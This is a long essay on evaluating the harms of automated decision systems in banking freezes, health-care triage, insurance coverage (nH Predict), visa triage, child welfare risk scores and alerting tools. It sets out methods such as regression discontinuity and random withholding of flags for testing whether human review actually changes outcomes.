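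Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, asks firms each year how many customers they dropped for reasons related to financial crime. Its *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives a total of 453,230 for 2024–25, up from 408,218 the year before and 45,091 in 2016–17. The earlier figures covered retail and wholesale banks, so the latest one may not be strictly comparable.

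In GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, a think-tank researcher argues that nobody believes all the customers who lost accounts are criminals, while the trade body UK Finance replies that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation". Both could be right, because a bank may drop a customer it considers too risky without proving they did anything wrong. If 5% of the closures were mistakes, about 22,700 customers would have wrongly lost their bank in one year. The published total does not show the actual share of mistakes, or how many closures began with an automated alert.

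Annual totals also don't show how long customers can go without their money. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes the owner of a precious-metals business in San Diego who says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it and still had the money 18 months later. He is suing the bank. This is only his side of the dispute, and it is unclear whether software played any part, but an evaluator who only counted closures would count him the same as someone who got their balance back the next day.

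### Why customers get no reasons

The law sometimes prevents a bank from explaining why it froze an account. In the US, a bank that files a suspicious activity report may not tell anyone involved in the transaction that it did so. In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. These "tipping-off" rules exist because a money launderer who learned of a report could move the money, destroy records or warn others.

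The rules also affect customers whom nobody has reported. If a bank explained every freeze except those that involved a report, customers who got no explanation could infer that the bank had reported them. The safest policy is therefore to give everyone the same vague answer. Call centre staff may also not know why the software froze an account.

But tipping-off rules protect the report and the investigation, and rarely give a bank a reason to hide the freeze itself, which the customer will discover the next time her card fails. Bank of America's letters to Californians mentioned fraudulent or suspicious activity but not that the bank had frozen the account, which is almost the opposite of what secrecy would require. A bank can usually confirm a freeze and ask for proof of identity without revealing whether it has reported anyone.

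New British rules require banks to give at least 90 days' notice of an account closure and a specific explanation, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. The rules apply to contracts agreed from 28 April 2026. Providers can choose whether to extend them to older contracts, so many existing customers may not benefit (Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*). In the US, outsiders will find it harder to spot patterns in freezes because the CFPB will stop publishing customers' written complaints (Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*).

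### Whether an automatic freeze is itself a decision

Banks have good reasons for treating a freeze as a precaution. Stolen money can pass through several accounts within minutes, so if a bank waited for an employee to review the case, the account would often be empty and the victim might never recover the money. A hold keeps the money in place while the bank finds out whom it belongs to. If every hold counted as a decision with a right to reasons and an appeal, a bank would owe both even to a customer who cleared up the problem by replying to a text message. Many lawmakers have accepted some version of this argument and excluded fraud detection from their rules on AI.

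The law requires some holds. A bank must freeze the assets of anyone on a sanctions list. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money generally commits an offence if it makes the payment without consent from the National Crime Agency. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the payment must wait up to another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. A good explanation from the customer doesn't allow the bank to lift such a hold, even though the bank's own suspicion led to it.

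But a freeze cuts a customer off at once, as the pause in Ruth's payments did, whatever an employee decides later. Calling the freeze an interim measure also assumes a further step will follow, and Bank of America did not plan one for the people its filter rejected. The account stayed frozen unless the customer acted, so the filter's rejection was the final decision for anyone who gave up on the phone queue.

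The need for speed justifies letting software act before a person does, but it does not explain why nobody reviews the account for the next five weeks. Speed was also a weaker argument for Bank of America's filter than for a system that stops payments, because the filter screened reports of withdrawals that had already happened. Freezing a whole account with no date for a review is effectively a decision, whereas holding one payment until an employee reviews it the next morning can reasonably be called a precaution.

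The CFPB could condemn the Californian freezes without settling this question. US consumer law prohibits unfair practices whether or not anyone made a decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The bureau also applied a separate law that requires a bank to investigate a report of theft before rejecting it. That law covered the refused refunds, but not the freezes that came with them.

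## Finding the harm to people ranked low: health care and visa triage

A patient whom a hospital's software ranks too low for extra care may never find out, whereas a customer whose bank freezes her account finds out the next time her card fails. The patient gets no letter and has no refusal to appeal. If she later arrives at the emergency department, she and her doctors will probably attribute the visit to her illness.

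The hospital may not notice either. Ruth's benefits agency opened a file when its software flagged her, so an evaluator can trace what followed, but nobody opens a file on a patient because she wasn't selected. The patient's medical record can also mislead, because without a test she gets no diagnosis, and the low rank may then look right. An evaluator therefore has to compare what later happened to different groups of people.

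A low rank is not in itself a mistake, because a programme with 500 places has to leave out everyone ranked below 500th. The evaluator needs to know whether missing the programme left people worse off, and whether people with greater needs lost places to people with lesser needs.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Suppose a hospital scores 20,000 patients by expected need, and a nurse regularly phones everyone who scores 80 or more. Comparing the patients who get calls with those who don't would be misleading. The patients who get calls are sicker, so they may have more emergency admissions even if the calls help.

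A fairer comparison, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, uses only patients near the cut-off. Someone who scores 79 is almost as ill as someone who scores 80, but only the second gets the calls. Suppose 400 patients score 80 or 81, and 48 of them (12%) have an emergency admission in the next year. Another 400 score 78 or 79, and 72 of them (18%) do. Since the two groups were about equally ill, the calls are the most likely explanation for the difference, and roughly 24 patients below the cut-off may have gone to hospital because nobody phoned them. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 11 percentage points, so a careful evaluator would add more years of data.

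The method fails if staff can raise the score of a patient they are worried about to 80, because the two groups then differ in more than the calls. An unusually large number of scores of exactly 80 would be a warning sign. The method also fails if a score of 80 triggers something else, such as a free prescription. And it can't be used to learn about a very sick patient whom the model scored at 30. The hospital would have to examine a random sample of low-ranked patients to find her, much as Bank of America's staff sampled alerts below their threshold.

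If admissions were equally common on both sides of the line, missing the calls would have done no measurable harm to patients just below it. Nobody can check this unless the hospital keeps the scores and later outcomes of the people it did not select.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The best-known study of patients ranked too low instead examined whether equal scores meant equal need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analysed a commercial model at a large American teaching hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital used the model to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. For patients below that line but above the 55th percentile,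 it asked their doctors to consider whether the programme would benefit them.

The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the hospital treated expected cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients.

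The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients' care, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The model correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital treated it as lower need.

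To estimate how many Black patients the hospital had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the model's developer to make it predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

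The figures describe a model from more than a decade ago. They measure unequal selection, but the study did not establish how many of the patients who missed the programme became sicker as a result. That would require comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need because it misses undiagnosed illness. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was wider.

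Anyone judging a similar tool should ask what quantity it predicts and whether that quantity would be the same for two equally ill people. Past hospital visits, for example, would make a patient who can't take time off work look healthier than one who can.

### Sepsis alerts and breast screening

A model can also miss people because it is bad at finding them. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells hospitals an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

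| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alert missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It did pick out 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Not all the patients in the 1,709 missed cases were harmed, since doctors and nurses watch for sepsis anyway and often recognised it themselves. A missed case becomes dangerous when staff take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

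Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the Michigan figures describe an old version. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the same old version and found that it did little better than chance when only the scores produced before clinicians began to act on a suspicion of sepsis were counted. A model's score can reflect a doctor's suspicion because the medical records it uses include the tests she orders, so an evaluator should check whether the model's warnings come before the doctor suspects the illness.

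Other alerts have helped patients. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on an alert in random order, and deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with it, after statistical adjustment. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state, not machine learning. The trial is good evidence that prompting staff to look at a patient can save lives, but it did not test whether a more complicated model would work better.

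The strongest recent evidence for AI triage comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, but the rest went to only one. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or the usual one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and that they did 44% less reading with AI support.

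Each woman with a low score lost a second reader, so some cancers in this group could have been missed even though screening with AI found more cancers overall. Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between an all-clear and the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial can't exclude a small increase, but it makes a large hidden harm unlikely. Other triage tools need an equivalent measure, chosen in advance, of what happens to the people they rank low.

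### nH Predict: an estimate of how long care should last

Older Americans can get Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages this care for insurers using a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the stay will last. A patient with a short predicted stay is in a similar position to one a hospital ranks low, except that she receives a notice when her coverage ends and can appeal.

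Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool estimated. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

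UnitedHealth denies the allegations. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but only its 122 or so physician medical directors can refuse it. The company says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says the tool helps staff and families prepare for a discharge, such as by arranging home care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it "a guide".

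But the company's memorandum also describes how the tool could affect patients even if no doctor sees its estimate. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care. Suppose two patients each need 20 days, but the tool estimates 14 days for one and 20 for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews to match, the first patient is reviewed six days before the second and could be mistakenly denied care they still need. UnitedHealth Group replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment and that Medicare itself requires periodic assessments. An evaluator could test how much the estimate matters by comparing review dates, coverage end dates and hospital readmissions among patients with equal needs but different estimates.

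Potter explains that the 90% error rate critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the error rate among unappealed denials would be lower than 90%. But very ill patients with no family to help them may be less likely to appeal, even when their cases are strong.

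An insurer may reverse a denial without believing it was wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant those it receives. If it upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's official quality rating. A better estimate of wrongful denials would come from having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

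By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which cases patients would appeal and win, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. An insurer could use such predictions to avoid mistaken denials, or to concentrate denials on people unlikely to challenge them.

Evidence on denial rates is suggestive but doesn't isolate the tool's effect. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2024 that the share of requests for post-hospital care that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Those requests were for advance approval, whereas Lokken lost coverage while already receiving care. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse such requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for them in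 May 2023. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices and did not account for Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of this kind of care.

In a July 2026 letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited newer data from the health department's inspector general. When nursing home residents needed skilled nursing care, naviHealth's denial rate was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. Comparing similar people across insurers is closer to what an evaluator needs, but the comparison would still have to account for differences in how ill the residents were.

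### The state of the nH Predict case

A judge dismissed most of the patients' claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived, because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, which could help test the claim about the 1% target. It does not have to disclose the tool's data or source code, so the patients' experts can't rebuild the model as journalists did with Rotterdam's.

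The dispute has since turned to whether customers overpaid for insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that they did, because they did not get the claims review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The patients objected that the company had raised this defence too late, but the court allowed it on 1 September, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admitted that Lokken's care after the denial was not covered, but denied wrongdoing and said the case was unsuitable for a class action.

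Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. The court may postpone those dates, because in September it asked both sides to propose extensions. It has put off ruling on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

The answer to that question may not settle whether the tool harmed patients. Even if UnitedHealth proved that a doctor made every denial, some patients might still have lost care early because of when their reviews took place. The patients could also prove a breach of contract without showing how many of them still needed care when their coverage ended.

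### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department triages visitor visa applications from abroad with a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts them into tiers by complexity. In the simplest cases, the system can automatically find the applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for any other reason to keep them out. Officers decide eligibility in the remaining cases.

Canadian government bodies must assess such systems with a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels. According to *Is This Not Enough?*, the department's answers put this system at level 2, or moderate impact. That level requires safeguards such as outside review, basic bias testing and a way for staff to override the system. The assessment found "little to no impact" on applicants' rights and freedoms, partly because the system automates only favourable findings.

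Officers do not learn the triage rules or see the system's analysis of an application. As with Universal Credit advances, this keeps the output from influencing the officer but does not shorten anyone's wait. An applicant outside the simplest tier is not told her tier and has no triage decision to challenge.

Sorting applications does not necessarily slow the complex ones. If automation saves officers time on simple files and the department moves those officers to harder ones, everyone could get an answer sooner. If the department instead cuts staff or takes on more simple files, only applicants with simple files gain. *Is This Not Enough?* argues that the benefits go mainly to people who already looked low-risk, while complex cases get little relief. This is plausible, but the study did not measure waiting times by tier.

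Its evidence about applicants comes from Reddit. Of 3,227 posts on Canadian immigration, only about 5% fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. Some users tracked the official processing time as it rose from around 210 days to over 390. Others described how a delay or refusal would affect them, including a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her before her due date in November. These accounts show why a wait can matter more than the official rating suggests, but they can't show that triage caused the wait, because applicants don't know their tier and the number of applications also affects waiting times.

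The department could find out by publishing waiting times for each tier from before and after it introduced the system, broken down by nationality. The assessment mentions bias testing by gender but has little on nationality, which applicants often suspect affects their chances. The department could also send a random sample of the simplest applications through the ordinary queue, without telling officers which ones they were. Any difference in waiting time would show how much time the faster tier saves, and the share that officers refused would show how often they disagree with the automatic findings.

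### Emergency triage under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the danger that a person's place in a queue can create, but mainly in emergencies. Point 5(d) of its high-risk list covers emergency services and triage, and in draft guidelines the European Commission justifies this entry by citing the risk to people's lives, health and property in critical situations.

One example in the draft is a system that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to any that sound life-threatening. The call-taker decides what to do, but the system is still high-risk because it classifies the calls. Treating the system as high-risk suits harm by omission, since a caller the system misses stays in the queue and the call-taker has no alert to question. The draft also covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department without diagnosing them, and a chatbot that judges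 the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Triage software that counts as a medical device may be high-risk under separate provisions on regulated products.

Scheduling medical appointments falls outside point 5(d). The European Commission reasons that it is not one of the listed uses and does not relate to life-threatening emergencies. This makes sense for software that only finds a free slot, since it spares clinics with online calendars from the high-risk duties, but less so for software that decides who waits. A suspicious lump is not an emergency, but an appointment eight weeks late could affect the patient's chances of survival. Scheduling software can also cause unequal waits on the day of the appointment. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani and colleagues found that double-booking patients likely to miss appointments could make Black patients wait about 30% longer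 at the clinic.

The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would not fall under point 5(d) either, because it was used to choose patients for long-term support. It might be high-risk under the entry on public services if a public health authority used it to decide who was eligible.

The draft also leaves out software that estimates healing time to help hospitals manage beds. These estimates resemble nH Predict's predicted length of stay. If a hospital uses them only to plan next week's beds, a mistake inconveniences the hospital. But if staff start asking why a patient is still there on her predicted discharge day, the same mistake could lead them to send her home too soon.

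## Testing whether human review changes the outcome

A hospital that uses predicted discharge dates can truthfully say that a doctor sends every patient home. UnitedHealth says much the same about its medical directors, and Ruth's agency about its officers. Such statements show who made the decision but not whether that person would have decided differently without the software, which an evaluator can measure.

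### The influence measure

The influence of an output is the probability of an adverse outcome when staff see the output, minus the probability for the same kind of case when they don't. The adverse outcome might be a refused claim, a closed account or an arrest.

Suppose Ruth's agency takes 1,000 claims that its model has flagged and puts them all in one review queue, but shows officers the flag on only 500 of them, chosen at random. Officers refuse 150 of the claims with a visible flag (30%) and 60 of the claims with a hidden flag (12%). Because the split was random, the two groups should contain about the same share of fraud, so seeing the flag raised the refusal rate by 18 percentage points.

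The flag caused at least 60% of the refusals (18 divided by 30), so at least about 90 of the 150 claimants would have kept their benefit if the officer had not seen it. The share could be higher because a flag can also prevent a refusal, for instance by prompting an officer to look for a missing document. If the flag prevented 20 refusals, it must have caused 110 to produce a net increase of 90.

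Some of the extra refusals may be correct, catching fraud that officers would otherwise have missed. To check, the agency could ask experienced staff to decide all 210 refused claims again without seeing any flags. If they found 40 wrongful refusals among the 150 made with the flag shown and 10 among the 60 made without it, showing the flag led to about 60 more correct refusals and 30 more wrongful ones.

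The result also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts, such as a paused payment instead of a refusal. Ruth's agency pauses payment on every flagged claim. Suppose it ignored 500 randomly chosen flags, and payment was paused on only 10 of those claims, for other reasons. Acting on flags would then raise the share of paused payments from 2% to 100%, an effect of 98 percentage points.

Hiding a flag from officers, as the Department for Work and Pensions does, removes only its influence on their decision. To measure all of a flag's effects, an agency has to ignore some flags altogether.

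### Ways to measure influence

Randomly withholding the model's flags gives the clearest answer. Officers still review every claim in the queue, as they did before the agency had a model, which may reassure managers who worry that hiding flags lets fraud through. Getting enough cases is a more practical difficulty. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way with 500 claims in each group, but about 16 with 50, so a measured influence of 18 points could really be anywhere from 2 to 34. Experienced officers may also learn to guess which claims the model flagged, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

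An evaluator who can't withhold outputs may be able to compare cases on either side of a cut-off, as with the hospital scores. If software labels claims "high risk" from 75 points upwards, a jump in refusals at 75 would suggest that officers respond to the label. This comparison needs only existing records, but it measures the label's effect near the cut-off, not the effect of seeing a score at all.

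Planted test cases show directly whether reviewers catch wrong outputs. The evaluator takes 100 old claims known to be honest, changes the names, randomly gives half a false high score and half a low one, and puts them in the ordinary queue. If officers refuse 15 of the 50 with high scores and 5 of the 50 with low scores, the false scores raised wrongful refusals from 10% to 30%. Planted cases can also test whether reviewers catch rare mistakes that might take years to occur naturally. However, reviewers may recognise the fakes and take more care with them, and realistic ones are hard to write for work that involves interviews or home visits.

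### Why agreement proves little

Organisations often defend human review by reporting how often staff agree with the system or overrule it. These rates can be misleading, as in the example of two hypothetical agencies. Both review only flagged claims, so an officer who refuses a claim is agreeing with the system.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when officers see the flag | 30% | 90% |
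| Refused when the flag is hidden | 12% | 90% |
| Agreement with the flag | 30% | 90% |
| Influence of the flag | 18 points | 0 points |

Agreement rates alone don't show whether officers defer to the software. Officers at Agency B agree with most flags, but they reach the same result without them, perhaps because the agency's model is good at finding claims with obvious defects. Officers at Agency A overrule 70% of flags, but most of their refusals would not have happened without a flag.

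The same problem affects the "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA case, where the evidence that banks relied on the score was how often their decisions matched it. A bank could reply that it would have refused the same people after reading their files.

An agency can test whether a score influences its officers by having them record a provisional decision before they see the score, then record any change afterwards. These changes are much better evidence of influence than agreement between the score and the final decision, though they miss cases where an officer expected a high score and made the provisional decision to fit it.

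### Child welfare workers who ignored the score

Douglas County, Colorado, used this order when it introduced a risk score for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. The county's model uses 460 pieces of information, mostly about a family's past, to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Scores run from 1 to 20. A child who scored 20 had a 35% chance of removal, compared with less than 5% for one who scored below 9.

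The county randomly assigned teams to meet with or without access to the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. Teams with access had instructions to discuss and assess each report before opening the score. When the score matched their view, they noted the match and moved on, so readers cannot infer from the agreement whether the score influenced them.

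Caseworkers found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one called them "useless". When a score contradicted their assessment, they usually explained it away. One caseworker guessed that a report would score 8, learned that the score was 15, and stuck with 8. Teams declined to investigate at least two reports that scored 19. They argued that the model put too much weight on old events or on alcohol, and that it could not account for, for example, a family already seeing a social worker.

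Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. The reports scored 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards investigating. Scores may have had slightly more influence than this suggests, since one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Eiermann and colleagues also point to the larger trial, in which caseworkers who could see scores seemed slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger.

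Scores had no statistically significant link to decisions. But the sample was small, so the odds of investigation could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher when a score was ten points higher. The caseworkers also knew they were on camera, and the tool was new to them. The transcripts are therefore stronger evidence about how people reason with a score than about how much it influences their decisions.

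Independent reviewers can also be poorly informed. Caseworkers were right that the model did not use the current report, but some wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records, and some admitted they had not read the training material. An official who overrules a score for a mistaken reason is still exercising independent judgment, but the family may be no better off.

Correcting a tool also takes time. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at an agency where caseworkers did extra "repair work" to make up for faulty tools. The caseworkers had to fit this around their other duties, so an agency that relies on staff to catch errors should allow time for it.

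### A score that may have spared families an investigation

Another county in the western United States introduced a very similar score in December 2021. Because of a software limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference and about 130,000 records to estimate the score's effect. Stanford Law School partly funded the study, and Vaithianathan works at the university centre that helped Douglas County develop its tool.

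The main effect was on families whom the model rated low-risk. In the simplest comparison, teams followed up 58% of low-risk reports when they did not use the tool and 44% when they did. Adjusting for differences between supervisors, dates and types of report reduces the gap from 14 points to about 9. The score did not increase follow-up of high-risk reports. If these estimates are right, the score spared some low-risk families an investigation. The effect faded over time, even though teams used the tool more often.

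The size of this effect is open to doubt for good reasons. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that they could only compare mornings with afternoons after the launch, and the two sessions handled somewhat different reports. Unreliable time records ruled out the design described in the study's abstract, which compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. Across 12,243 records from the period after the launch, morning teams followed up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what the headline result would suggest. The reduction appears in a smaller set of 6,845 records. Supervisors could also choose whether to open the score, so the cases in which they did may have been unusual.

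Haim and Vaithianathan also compared cases on either side of the tool's colour boundaries. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams were more likely to follow up cases just inside red than cases just inside orange, and more likely to choose a formal investigation. Seemingly minor design choices, such as where red begins, may therefore affect which families are investigated.

An evaluator should consider that a score's influence may improve decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the model predicted removals better than the teams' own decisions did. They suggest that agencies could presume that high-risk reports need investigation unless a team gives reasons against it. They also cite Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a similar tool, which found fewer hospital-reported injuries to children. On this view, a team that ignores an accurate score leaves children in danger and troubles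 families needlessly.

The argument is strongest when the model predicts what the reviewer has to decide. Here the model predicted whether the agency would later remove a child, and it did not use the current allegation, so it could not account for a new injury. A rule that made teams justify every disagreement with the model would increase the influence of its good predictions, but also of predictions that missed relevant facts.

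### When a lead becomes an arrest

Child welfare teams discuss each report together, which Haim and Vaithianathan think makes them less likely to defer to the system's output. An official working alone may find it harder to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Overruling the output takes effort, and an official who overrules a correct warning can expect more blame than one who follows a wrong one.

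Face recognition makes this worse because the software searches a database for the face that most resembles the suspect's. If it picks an innocent person, that person will probably look like the suspect to a detective too, so comparing the two photographs again adds little. A proper check needs other evidence, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

Some police forces try to prevent mistakes by labelling face recognition matches as leads only. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when one of its detectives investigated a cheque fraud. Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing the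 detective, who he says failed to verify his identity.

In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The ruling does not establish what the detective did. If Osorio's account is correct, nobody made the check that the department's policy required, and the suspect had to provide the missing evidence himself.

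CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes another lawsuit and puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years at over a dozen. These cases show that a "leads only" label can fail, but not how often. Estimating the failure rate would require the number of searches, the share that led to an arrest, and the evidence police had before each arrest. A police force could collect data on that evidence by requiring detectives to record the independent evidence before they apply for a warrant.

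### The Baltimore County gun alert

Reviewers can also reject an output correctly and quickly without preventing the harm. Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in footage from its schools' security cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software raised an alert about Taki Allen, a student who had been eating a bag of Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

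Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

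Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. He and three other teenagers sued the company, the county and several officials in November 2026. They allege that officers ordered all four to their knees.

Two groups of people reviewed the alert before the principal acted on it. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's staff check the software's findings before forwarding them to the school system. According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's staff passed the alert on. They may have deferred to the software, or the image may have been unclear. The state's inspector general for education found that the object in the student's hand and the hand's position and angle had triggered the alert.

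The school system's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal called for help, but the principal had not seen the cancellation. The principal had opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image, and the inspector general found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The Banner reports that the alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The school system says that staff outside its safety office receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", but anyone who believes they have just seen a student with a gun is likely to act.

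The alert also changed as people passed it on. The reviewers saw an image that software had flagged and that might or might not show a gun. The officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Nothing in the official timeline indicates that they knew a computer had raised the alarm or that their own department's representative had helped to cancel it. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police become involved, according to WMAR, a Baltimore television station.

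The reviewers' record also shows that an agreement rate proves little about whether review prevents harm. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. People rejected nearly every output, yet four teenagers say they faced armed police because of one that people had already rejected.

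There is a reasonable case for alerting many people at once. If the student had been carrying a gun, the principal would have needed to know immediately, and people might have died during a review. But this review took two minutes at most. An evaluator can compare such a delay with the harm it would prevent. To do so, they would need to record when each person receives the alert, when reviewers cancel it and when everyone learns of the cancellation.

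### Colorado's definition as a checklist

Colorado's new law on automated decisions defines meaningful human review. Under the definition, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision and must meet four further conditions. The definition is legally binding only for decisions the law covers, but anyone can use it to examine a review process.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for |
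|---|---|
| Has authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Cases in which reviewers overruled the system, and whether a supervisor had to agree |
| Considers the relevant primary evidence available | Records of which documents reviewers opened, and for how long |
| Has training in how to conduct the review | Attendance records and course material |
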